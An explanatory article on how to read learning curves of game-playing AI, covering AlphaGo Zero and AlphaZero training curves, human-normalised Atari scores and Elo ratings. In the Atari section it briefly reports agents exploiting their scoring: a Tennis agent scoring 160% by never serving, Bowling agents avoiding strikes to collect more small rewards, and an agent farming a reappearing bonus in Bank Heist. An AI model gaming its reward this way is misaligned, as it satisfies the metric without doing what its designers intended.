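# Interpreting learning curves of game-playing AI systems across different games

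## What a learning curve shows and the three kinds reported for games

A learning curve is a plot of performance against experience, time or computation. The idea comes from psychology. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus reported how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables. The English term seems to date from 1903, according to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021). By 1958 Frank Rosenblatt was using such curves to analyse his perceptron, an early neural network.

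The learning curve has become the usual way to report progress in game-playing AI. It plots a score or rating against hours, games played or calendar years. Reading one requires a few terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards instead of worked examples.

### Agents, environments and runs

The agent is the program that chooses the moves. The environment is the game the agent interacts with, including the rules, what the agent observes, the actions it may take, the scoring and the time limits. In the Atari game Breakout, the environment supplies screen images and accepts joystick moves. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action, such as "move the paddle towards the ball". A reward is the number the environment gives the agent after an action, such as points for a broken brick, or +1 for a win and −1 for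 a loss at the end of a game of Go. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the starting weights of a neural network. Two Breakout runs that differ only in seed can end with very different scores. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) compare an algorithm to a subspecies of rat in a maze experiment, and the agent produced by each run to an individual rat. By this comparison, a curve from a single run describes one agent rather than the algorithm as a whole.

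Self-play is training in which a system plays against copies of itself, such as a Go program playing both black and white. A harness is the software around a language model that shows it the game, passes on its actions and controls what stays in its memory. The harness can greatly affect how well the model plays. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

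A small example shows how these parts make a curve. Patterson and colleagues trained one agent on a simple maze with a reward of 1 at the exit, discounted by 1% for every step, so that a near-perfect route of 15 to 17 steps earns about 0.85. The curve starts a little under 0.2 because the agent happened to find the exit early. It then stays flat at zero for a while, climbs to about 0.85 and remains there. The flat stretch is one very long second episode, although it looks like a period in which nothing happened. Patterson and colleagues plot an episode's return at every step of that episode, so a longer episode takes up more of the plot. When they ran 30 agents with the same algorithm on the same maze, the best and worst agents differed widely.

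In larger games, researchers usually measure performance separately from training. They pause training after a given number of steps, let the agent play a batch of evaluation episodes, and plot the average return as one point on the curve. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes this procedure.

### Training, practice and year-by-year curves

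Three quite different plots go by the name of learning curve in reports about games.

A training curve shows one system's performance while its weights, the adjustable numbers inside its neural network, are changing. The horizontal axis shows the amount of training, measured in steps, games or hours. The network keeps what it has learned when training stops. Viering and Loog reserve "learning curve" for performance on unseen data plotted against the number of training examples, and "training curve" for performance during training, but acknowledge that many researchers call both "learning curves". Papers on games mostly use "learning curve" to mean a training curve.

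A practice curve tracks a system that plays the same game repeatedly with fixed weights while keeping notes or a record. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, drew such curves for language models on 20 newly written text games with hidden rules, including one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The horizontal axis shows the attempt number, from one to five, or to ten in the harder games. The combination of model and record improves, and a fresh trial without the record starts from nothing. A control experiment supports this reading. Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4 normalised points between its first and last attempts when its prompt included the full history of earlier attempts. When Li and colleagues discarded the history after every attempt, it lost 5.1 points.

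A year-by-year curve plots the performance of the best or typical program at each date, so it doesn't show a single system learning. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2025) is a curve of this kind, covering 1985 to 2023. So is the chart by AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, of the top program on a Swedish rating list at the end of each year. The improvement in these curves comes from the people who build chess programs, helped by the people who build computers. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* estimates that it took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman play, a period that covers the development of successive programs rather than the training of one.

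This confusion is easy with recent models because their results are only months apart and their names are similar. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the standard harness. A line between those scores would be a year-by-year curve of two separate models, so its slope would not measure how fast either model learns a game. The harness may also have changed between the tests.

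### AlphaGo Zero, a training curve in full

The best-known training curve in games is that of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017. An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, trained first on human experts' games and beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and random play.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop. A neural network looks at a board position and produces a probability for every possible move, *p*, and an estimate of who will win, *v*. A search procedure then uses the network to explore likely continuations, 1,600 of them per move, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search yields a second set of move probabilities, *π*, usually better than the network's own. The program plays both sides of a game this way until somebody wins, and the result, *z*,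 is +1 or −1. Training then changes the network's weights, *θ*, to reduce the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − *π*ᵀ log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the last keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better games to learn from. Every 1,000 training steps, the new version played 400 games against the best version so far. It replaced that version in generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of those 400 games.

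The curve plots the strength of successive versions against hours of training. Strength is measured in Elo, a rating on which a lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. The curve rises steeply and then more gently, without the collapses that earlier work on self-play had led people to expect. AlphaGo Zero passed the human-trained comparison network within 24 hours and AlphaGo Lee after 36. Silver and colleagues stopped training at 72 hours, after 4.9 million games of self-play. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match played under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol games.

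The three days are elapsed time. McAllester (2020), in the lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, calculates that the self-play amounts to about eight years of thinking time, which DeepMind fitted into three days by running roughly a thousand games in parallel. Both figures are correct. A curve plotted against years of play would have the same shape as one plotted against hours, but it would leave a rather different impression.

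DeepMind then trained a second instance from scratch for about 40 days, using 29 million games and a network of 40 blocks of layers instead of 20. It reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, a version that used much the same method but began from human games. It also beat Master 89–11 in a direct match. Because the network was bigger and the training longer, we can't tell from comparing this run with the three-day run how much each change contributed. The 5,185 rating is also not strictly a point on the 40-day curve, because it comes from a tournament with 5 seconds of thinking per move, while the points on the curve come from games with 0.4 seconds per move. The same network without search was rated 3,055, so more than 2,000 points of the final rating depend on search during play.

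### The companion curve

The comparison network had the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, but Silver and colleagues trained it to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. They then tracked how often the move each network rated highest matched the move a professional had played. On this curve the order is reversed, with the human-trained network matching the professionals in 54.3% of positions and AlphaGo Zero matching them in 49.0% after three days of training.

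The much stronger player was worse at predicting the moves of strong human players, so the prediction curve alone would have misled a reader about which program was stronger. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a qualitatively different way of playing. The order in which it learned things fits that suggestion, since it understood ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn about in their first lessons, only late in training. But the larger network from the 40-day run was stronger still and matched the professionals slightly more often, at 51.3%, so greater strength does not always mean less resemblance to human play.

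Another curve shows the error in predicting who won professional games, on a scale where calling every game even would score 0.25. AlphaGo Zero has the lower error, 0.177 against 0.207 for the human-trained network, according to the paper's table of results, though a sentence in the text of one version reverses the order. Which of the two networks ranks higher therefore depends on the measure plotted.

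### Start, slope, plateau, final level and area

*Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) lists the features of a learning curve that help judge whether training on one task helps with another. The list is useful for reading any learning curve.

The start of the curve shows how well the system plays before it has learned anything from this game. AlphaGo Zero started with random play. The network trained on human games played better early on, as expected. A high start is evidence of preparation, but it doesn't show whether the system will go on to learn.

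The slope shows how fast the system improves. This is often measured by the time taken to reach a threshold, such as the 36 hours to AlphaGo Lee's level. The result depends on the threshold chosen, and a different one can favour a different system. The system that improves fastest is also not necessarily the best player. Among the models that Li and colleagues tested in a common harness, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, compared with 51.1 for Qwen 3.8 Max. Qwen improved fastest, by 6.3 points per episode compared with 5.2 for Claude.

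A plateau, where the curve goes flat, is evidence about whether more training would still help. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) calls the level a curve approaches the limit performance, and the place where it stops rising the saturation point. In practice it is hard to tell a true limit from a pause. The final level shows only how good the system was when the researchers stopped training it, and Taylor and Stone warn that two methods can end at the same level after very different amounts of experience.

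The area under the curve measures how much reward the system earned while learning, which matters if its mistakes during that time have consequences. For the maze agent, Patterson and colleagues report the average height of the curve, 0.827. When two curves cross, a single number like this doesn't show the crossing, and the winner can depend on when the plot ends. Suppose one agent climbs steadily to 80 points in 10 hours and stays there, while another takes 50 hours to climb to 90. The slower agent is the better player from about hour 44, but by area it is still behind at hour 100 and only catches up at hour 185.

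### Questions to put to any curve

*Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec et al., 2024) compared the learning curves in a selection of influential reinforcement-learning papers and found no common practice on any aspect of them. The papers almost never justified their choices and sometimes did not state them. Readers can recover most of the missing information by asking four questions.

- Which game, exactly? The answer includes the rules, the time limits and what the agent gets to see. For AlphaGo Zero it is Go on the full board, with the rules supplied and 0.4 seconds per move.
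- Which scale? Points, ratings and percentages behave differently. It also matters whether the score comes from the training games themselves or from separate test games with deliberate experimenting switched off, and Huang and colleagues found both.
- Which unit of experience? An agent that spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first episode may play almost perfectly in its second. Plotted by episode, it seems to learn far faster than an agent that found the exit in 100 steps. Plotted by step, the advantage may vanish.
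- How many runs, and what does the shading around the line stand for? In the papers that Huang and colleagues examined it was variously the standard deviation, half of it, the full range from worst run to best, or a 95% confidence interval, and some had no shading at all. AlphaGo Zero's famous curve is the record of one run.

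## Score on the vertical axis: points and human baselines

Points are the simplest thing to plot on the vertical axis, and they work well for a single game. A Breakout agent whose average rises from 2 points to 400 has clearly improved. Points are harder to compare across games because their ranges differ. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, while Chopper Command scores run from 0 to 999,900 (Fan, 2021, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*). An average of the two depends almost entirely on the Chopper Command score.

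Researchers met this problem as soon as they began testing one program on many games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. According to the paper, scores from different games are hard to compare because each game counts points in its own way and some games are harder to learn than others. Rescaling the scores can correct only for the different ways of counting points.

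Researchers have tried several ways of rescaling scores. One was to divide an agent's score by the score of a player pressing buttons at random. In Freeway the random player scores close to 0, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 turned into thousands, while in Asteroids no learning agent got above 1. Another was to give the worst of the competing programs 0 and the best 1. This keeps every score between 0 and 1 but doesn't show how good the best program is. In Venture one program scored 1 although none of them came close to a human's score.

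Bellemare and colleagues had doubts about the obvious alternative, a human score. People often play without trying to maximise their score, and they bring knowledge from outside the game that a program lacks.

### The human-normalised score

The human reference won anyway. The human-normalised score puts random play at 0% and a chosen human result at 100%:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

DeepMind used human-normalized scores in 2015 to present DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned Atari games from the screen image and the score. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula, using a professional games tester's score as the human baseline. Subtracting the random-play score matters because some games award points for almost any action. In Crazy Climber, for example, random play earns 10,781 points.

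DeepMind trained a separate network on each of 49 games. These are the published scores for three of them:

| Game | Random | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Alien | 227.8 | 6,875 | 3,069 | 43% |
| Bowling | 23.1 | 154.8 | 42.4 | 15% |

DQN's human-normalized score in Breakout is (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or about 13.27. DQN scored more than seven times as many points in Alien as in Breakout, but its Alien result is much weaker relative to the human baseline.

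### One agent, three summaries

To describe DQN with one number, a researcher has to combine the games. The mean of these three percentages is 462%, the median is 43%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 94%. Depending on the summary, DQN appears more than four times as good as the tester, less than half as good, or nearly as good.

Breakout alone accounts for 96% of the total behind the 462% mean. Averaging over more games reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. DQN's mean over all 49 games was 241%, and nearly half of that came from Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout. Its median was 94%, and it beat the human tester in 23 games.

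In Video Pinball, random play earned 16,257 points and the human tester 17,298, a gap of only 1,041, so every further 1,041 points adds another 100% to the human-normalized score. The blog post *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain* (2017) works through a published comparison of DQN with its successor, Double DQN. Double DQN's mean score was about 37% higher than DQN's with Video Pinball included and 19% higher without it.

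The median resists such outliers, but it doesn't reflect how far the other scores are from it. The median of the three games would still be 43% if DQN had doubled its Breakout score or learned nothing in Bowling.

The geometric mean responds to ratios, so doubling the normalised score has the same effect in every game. When we divide one agent's geometric mean by another's, the human reference cancels out, so a different human tester could not change which agent is ahead. However, a single zero makes the whole mean zero. DQN scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, the same as random play, so its geometric mean over the 49 games is 0.

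### Who the human was

The 100% line in 2015 was the average score of one professional tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes. The tester played without sound on the same emulator as DQN and could not pause or reload. DQN had about 38 days of play in each game. A score of 100% therefore matches a competent player after two hours of practice, which is far below the limit of human ability.

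In Seaquest, a submarine game, a program's score relative to humans depends heavily on which person sets the baseline. Bellemare and colleagues had recorded a beginner who had never played an Atari game and averaged 156 points, while the professional tester averaged 20,182. One of the 2012 learning programs scored 665, which is about 1,160% against the beginner and 3% against the tester.

Even the professional reference is not one fixed set of numbers. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) credits its table of human scores to the 2015 DQN work, but several entries differ from the 2015 figures. Here is what the two sets do to DQN's original scores:

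| Game | DQN | Human (2015) | Result | Human (2026 table) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 71.8 | 4.3 | 1,707% | 12.1 | 598% |
| Assault | 3,359 | 1,496 | 246% | 742 | 604% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,311 | 15,693 | 13% | 6,951.6 | 30% |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 20,182 | 26% | 42,054.7 | 12% |

Some human reference scores look even rougher. For Elevator Action, Carnival and Air Raid, *ANO* (2026) uses human scores of exactly 3,000, 4,000 and 3,000 from an earlier paper. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) allows either an average or a best human score in the same formula, so readers have to check which one a given percentage is based on.

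The zero point, a random player's score, is also a choice. The 2015 random player chose a new action ten times a second, which DeepMind considered about the fastest a person can press the fire button. DQN could act fifteen times a second, an inconsistency that the 2017 blog post calls bizarre. The difference probably matters little, since using a random player that acted on every frame changed DQN's normalised score by more than 5% in only six games.

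For a single game, the formula only shifts and stretches the vertical axis, so the reference doesn't change the shape of the curve or which of two agents is ahead. The reference matters when scores are averaged across games, because it determines how much a point in each game counts. With the 2015 figures, one extra point adds 3.3 percentage points to the normalized score in Breakout but only 0.015 in Alien.

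### World records as the reference

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, used the human world record as the baseline instead of the tester's score. They found records for 58 games. On the usual tester-based scale, the median record was about 4,400% and the mean 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading agent that combines six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%.

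SABER, a benchmark by Toromanoff and colleagues, keeps the formula but sets the record at 100%. They used it to test Rainbow-IQN, an improved version of Rainbow, after training it for 200 million frames. Its mean score was about 31%, and it beat the record in 4 of the 58 games. Its median score was 3.1%, so in half the games it had covered about 3% or less of the distance from random play to the record.

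The time limit on episodes strongly affects scores. With episodes cut off at five minutes, Rainbow-IQN's mean was 17.6% and it beat no records. With a 30-minute limit, its mean was 20.2% and it beat one record, and with no limit, its mean was 31% and it beat four. In an easy game such as Atlantis, the agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. Many strong agents reach the same ceiling under the 30-minute limit, and the small differences between their scores mean very little.

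World records are biased in the other direction, because a record is the best result anyone has registered, often after hours of play, while Rainbow-IQN's score is an average over 100 consecutive episodes. The 3% therefore reflects stamina and the luck of a best attempt as well as skill. Toromanoff and colleagues also ran most games with only one seed. Still, the gap is large enough to show that beating the 2015 tester is weak evidence of superhuman play.

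Fan extended the record scale to all 57 games in the now-standard Atari set. On this scale, the DeepMind agent Agent57 has a mean of 125.92%, but a few huge scores can raise the mean, so Agent57 may not beat the typical record. Changing the reference scores can also change how agents rank. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, has a much higher median than Fan's own agent, GDI-H³, when measured against the usual human scores, but a lower median when measured against the records.

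### Capped scores and Agent57

The capped human-normalised score also stops a few games from dominating the average, by counting anything above 100% as 100% and anything below 0% as 0%. An agent can then raise its average only by improving at games where it is still below the human reference.

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) used this measure in *Agent57* for the first agent to pass the usual human reference in all 57 games. Agent57 adds a bonus to its reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helps in games where the first point may take hundreds of actions. It learns 32 policies, ranging from highly exploratory to focused only on points. Before each episode, a controller picks one, favouring those that have recently scored well in that game.

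| | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Games above the human reference | 57 | 51 |
| Capped mean | 100% | 89.9% |
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 0.03% |

MuZero leads on the mean and the median but on no other measure. It scored 27,469% in Beam Rider and did no better than random play in Venture. The capped mean and the low percentile are better guides to whether one method can learn all these games. They are of little use for judging how well it plays the games it can learn, and Fan objects that a capped score hides this. A capped score also has the same weakness as the human reference it depends on.

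Capping scores at the human reference also changes the learning curve. Agent57 passed the reference in 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, but the last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at normal speed. A capped curve is nearly flat for most of that time because it excludes further improvement in games the agent has already passed, while an uncapped mean can keep rising even if the agent makes no progress in Skiing. Badia and colleagues also used the highest point of each averaged curve as the final score, so "57 out of 57" means that the agent reached the human reference in every game at some point, though it may not have stayed there.

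### Equal percentages, unequal skill

Skiing also shows most clearly that the same percentage can mean different things in different games. Random play scores −17,098.1, the human −4,336.9 and a perfect run −3,272, so a perfect run is only 108%. In Breakout, 108% is 34 points, which is a modest start given that clearing a single screen of bricks is worth 448.

An agent can even get a high percentage by not playing. In Tennis, the 2015 human tester lost heavily, averaging −8.9, and random play averaged −23.8. An agent that never serves loses no points and stays at 0, so it scores 160%. Bellemare and colleagues had already found that doing nothing beat their learning programs in Tennis.

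A low percentage can be misleading too. In training, DQN and many later agents count every gain as +1, whatever its size. Toromanoff and colleagues found that in Bowling this teaches an agent to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time, because several small rewards then add up to more than one big one. DQN's 15% in Bowling may be due as much to this as to poor aim. In Bank Heist, their agent found a bonus that kept reappearing and collected it until time ran out.

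The human-normalised score still has good arguments in its favour. It is easier to read than a table of 57 raw scores. Its fixed reference also allows comparisons between papers published years apart, whereas a scale based on the competing programs may shift with every new program. Badia and colleagues accept that the tester's scores may understate what people can do, but defend them as a standard of "reasonable performance". Fan, one of the scale's critics, recommends reporting both its mean and its median.

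That defence holds for comparing agents if the papers use the same human scores and time limits, but it is much weaker for claiming that an agent is superhuman.

### Where Atari results stand in 2025 and 2026

Two games from the worked example show how much agents have improved on DQN using the same 200 million frames. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that MEME, a successor to Agent57, scores about 41,049 in Alien and 262 in Bowling. Against the 2015 human references, those scores are 614% and 181%, compared with 43% and 15% for DQN. Scores in some games have risen further since then. In Amidar, a maze game, *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) lists 7,280 points for MEME and 14,387 for the new agent BTR + RISE, whose score is about 839% of the human level.

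With that much training, the tester's level is no longer hard to reach in most games, but much of the current work gives agents far less training. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) reports that after 10 million frames, DreamerV3, which learns a model of each game and practises inside it, has a mean of 374% and a median of 125%, while DQN has a mean of 25% and a median of 12%.

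The strictest common limit is Atari 100k, which allows 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. This is close to the practice the tester had in 2015. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports that across 26 games at this limit, DreamerV3 has a mean of 125% but a median of only 49%. The individual games explain the gap. DreamerV3 scores 82 in Boxing, nearly seven times the tester's score, and 0 in Freeway, the same as random play. With roughly equal practice, the tester still does better than DreamerV3 in a typical game, even though the agent's mean is above 100%.

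The choice of summary statistic can also change how language models rank. *AI GameStore* (2026) scores them on 100 games, with the median human player set at 100. Claude Opus 4.5 is ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash by median, 8.6 to 7.3, but behind it by geometric mean, 5.9 to 6.3. The margins of error are much wider than either gap, so these scores don't establish which model is better. All the models tested scored far below the human median, but they date from 2025 and newer ones have since appeared.

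Atari researchers increasingly report several summaries of their scores. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), which covers ten hard games, gives the mean, the median, the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) and the optimality gap. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below 100%, with any score above 100% counted as no shortfall. The ranking of agents still depends on which part of the curve is summarized. Rainbow and another agent, IQN, swap places when the score covers all of training instead of the last tenth.

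*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) reports both the human-normalised score and how well an agent achieves the main goals described in the game's manual. It includes the second measure because an agent can earn a high score through behaviour quite unlike a human solution.

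## Rating on the vertical axis: Elo and its limits

Chess, shogi and Go have no running score to plot. A player wins, draws or loses against an opponent, so a learning curve for these games needs a measure built from results. The usual one is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. It turns the difference between two ratings into a prediction. If player A has the rating *R*_A and player B has the rating *R*_B, A's expected score per game is

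*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

In Elo, a player's expected score is the average number of points they should earn per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Every 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten, so a 400-point favourite is expected to score ten points for each one the opponent scores. Because draws earn half a point, the expected score can differ from the chance of winning. A player with an expected score of 0.76 might win 76 games in 100 and lose 24, or win 52 and draw 48.

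### How match results become ratings

Chess organisations traditionally adjust a player's rating after each game by *K*(*S* − *E*) points, where *S* is the actual score, *E* is the expected score, and *K* is a constant such as 16 or 32. With *K* = 32, a 200-point favourite gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss.

Researchers who already have all the results usually fit every rating at once with the Bradley–Terry model, choosing the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. The model gives each player a positive strength, *γ*, and sets A's expected score against B at *γ*_A / (*γ*_A + *γ*_B). Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, convert strength to an Elo rating with the formula 400 log₁₀ *γ*, so the two systems make identical predictions. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*,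 prove that when every pair has played equally often, the best fit makes each player's predicted total score equal its actual total.

Suppose A beats B by 64 to 36 over 100 games, and B beats C by 76 to 24. An Elo fit puts A 100 points above B and B 200 points above C. It predicts that A would score about 85 out of 100 against C, even if the two have never played each other.

That prediction makes ratings useful, but it rests on a strong assumption. If A and C play and A scores only 70, no three ratings can reproduce all three results, although the order of the players is clear. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that in real games the gaps between players often don't add up as Elo requires, even when stronger players beat weaker ones.

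### Why a rating belongs to a pool of opponents

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating doesn't change any prediction, so the zero point is a convention. *The Token Games* (2026), which rates language models on puzzle duels, sets the rating of the model that comes first alphabetically to 1,000.

Researchers link a rating to an outside scale by including opponents whose ratings they already know. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) does this for the language model QUEEN, which plays eight chess engines whose ratings on the Lichess website's scale are known. QUEEN's rating rises from 1,782 to 2,697 over seven rounds of training, with a dip of 105 points in the fifth. The finished models played 32 games each. A rating based on so few games is uncertain by more than 100 points either way, so the dip could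 easily be chance.

When a rating pool contains only versions of one program, the program's curve can rise because of gains that don't carry over to other opponents. Suppose each new version beats the previous one by 64 to 36. Each version then gains 100 Elo points, and after ten versions the curve has climbed 1,000. Under the Elo formula, the latest version's expected score against the first is 99.7%. But some of each gain may come from exploiting habits peculiar to the previous version. In that case, the program would have improved much less against humans or differently trained programs than the curve suggests.

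The mix of opponents also affects ratings. In rock-paper-scissors, three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively get equal ratings. If a second scissors player joins and everyone meets equally often, rock beats both scissors players and loses to paper, scoring 2 points out of 3, while paper scores only 1. The best-fitting Elo ratings put rock about 184 points above paper and predict that rock will score 74% against it, even though paper wins every time. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that anyone can inflate an agent's rating this way, by adding copies of an opponent it beats.

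Ratings in real pools also move when the players don't change. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) describes a leaderboard from Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle that rates language models on ten games. As the pool grew from 23 models to 39, GPT-5.5 fell from 311 to 284 and GPT-5.4 mini rose from 62 to 81. Neither model had changed, and the fit held the average rating of the 15 unchanged models fixed. Eight other models received a new harness in the same period, and all eight rose, including Claude Opus 4.6, which gained 101 points.

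### AlphaZero's three curves

AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, produced the best-known rating curves for several games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from random play (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). The algorithm and nearly all its settings were the same in each game. Every run lasted 700,000 training steps, with 4,096 board positions per step.

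To draw the curves, they held tournaments between successive versions at one second per move. Each tournament also included one outside program: Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi, or AlphaGo Lee in Go. They anchored each scale to that program's published rating. These are the points at which AlphaZero overtook its opponents, along with figures for the whole runs:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
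| Outside opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Lee |
| Hours to pass it | 4 | under 2 | 8 |
| Training steps to pass it | 300,000 | 110,000 | 165,000 |
| Length of full run | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Self-play games in full run | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Thinking time per self-play move | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms |

AlphaZero passed Stockfish in chess after four hours and AlphaGo Lee in Go after eight, but this doesn't show that Go is twice as hard. AlphaZero needed nearly twice as many training steps to pass its opponent in chess as in Go. The difference in games played is even larger. If the games came at an even rate, AlphaZero played about 19 million games of chess before passing Stockfish and about 5 million games of Go before passing AlphaGo Lee. Go took more hours because each move took five times as long to compute, although AlphaZero simulated 800 continuations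 per move in both games.

The opponents also differed in strength. Stockfish was the 2016 computer world champion and built on decades of work on chess programs. AlphaGo Lee was already outdated, rated more than 1,400 Elo points below the strongest AlphaGo Zero. Surpassing a stronger Go program would have taken longer than eight hours.

Shogi shows the problem most clearly. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives it about 10⁷¹ possible positions, compared with 10⁴⁷ for chess, and Silver and colleagues call it significantly harder in computational complexity. Yet AlphaZero passed its shogi opponent, Elmo, first. Shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions, so Elmo may have been easier to beat.

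A system can also learn a game quickly because its network suits that game. In Go, a local pattern works the same way almost anywhere on the board, which suits the kind of network AlphaZero uses. Silver and colleagues consider chess and shogi a poorer fit, because pieces can act across the whole board and some rules depend on the square.

*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives 30 hours for passing AlphaGo Lee, up from an earlier figure of 8, and 13 days for the full Go run, up from 34 hours. The figures for chess and shogi stayed almost the same. Although neither game has changed, Go now looks more than seven times as slow as chess.

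### Why some games have longer scales

The heights of the three curves aren't comparable either. In the 2017 matches, AlphaZero scored 64 out of 100 against Stockfish, 91 against Elmo and 60 against a three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. By the Elo formula, those scores correspond to leads of about 100, 400 and 70 points. The Go lead is small because the opponent was a closely related system, and the chess lead is small mainly because 72 of the 100 games were draws.

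A draw gives the weaker player half a point, so frequent draws keep the players' Elo ratings close. In the 2018 rematch against Stockfish, with different hardware and time limits, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Although it hardly ever lost, its lead was only about 52 Elo points.

Perfect play puts a ceiling on Elo ratings. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) estimates that a perfect chess player would be rated no higher than 3,500 to 3,600. The estimate rests on a guess that a leading program, with a little randomness added, could score 10% to 15% against any strategy. Those scores would put the perfect player about 380 or 300 points ahead, respectively, of the best program at the time, which was rated roughly 3,226. A commenter on the post objected that a perfect player could score more by steering an opponent into the positions where it goes wrong. The exact ceiling is uncertain, but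 it would help explain why AlphaZero was less than 700 points above the best humans in chess, while its lead in shogi and AlphaGo Zero's lead in Go both exceeded 1,500.

In smaller games, researchers can see the ceiling directly. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on Connect Four and compared them with a program that plays perfectly. Ratings rose steadily with network size, then flattened once the agents came within about 10 points of the perfect player. The game itself caused this plateau, since no agent can improve on perfect play.

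A game has a long scale when it allows many levels of skill, with players at each level reliably beating those at the level below. Plomecka and colleagues rated the same 39 models in chess and in a bargaining game with hidden preferences. The best and worst models were 1,648 points apart in chess and 317 apart in bargaining. At those gaps, the worst model's expected score against the best is less than 0.01% in chess and about 14% in bargaining. A 200-point gain is therefore a small part of the range in chess but most of the range in bargaining.

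The range of Elo ratings also depends on what counts as one game. A player who wins 60% of single games is rated 70 points above the opponent. If the same two players meet in best-of-three matches, the stronger wins about 65% of them, and the lead becomes 106 points even though neither player's skill has changed. Plomecka and colleagues count 100 hands of poker as one episode. A shorter episode would leave more to luck and bring the poker ratings closer together.

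### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

The players so far could be ranked by strength. Strength in a game is non-transitive when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. No single number per player can describe such a cycle.

Balduzzi and colleagues analyse a cycle that earlier researchers had observed among Go programs. It involves the older program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo. One version uses only the value network, which judges positions, and the other uses only the policy network, which chooses moves.

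| Match | Actual score of the first | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version v. policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version v. Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen v. value version | 60% | 42% |

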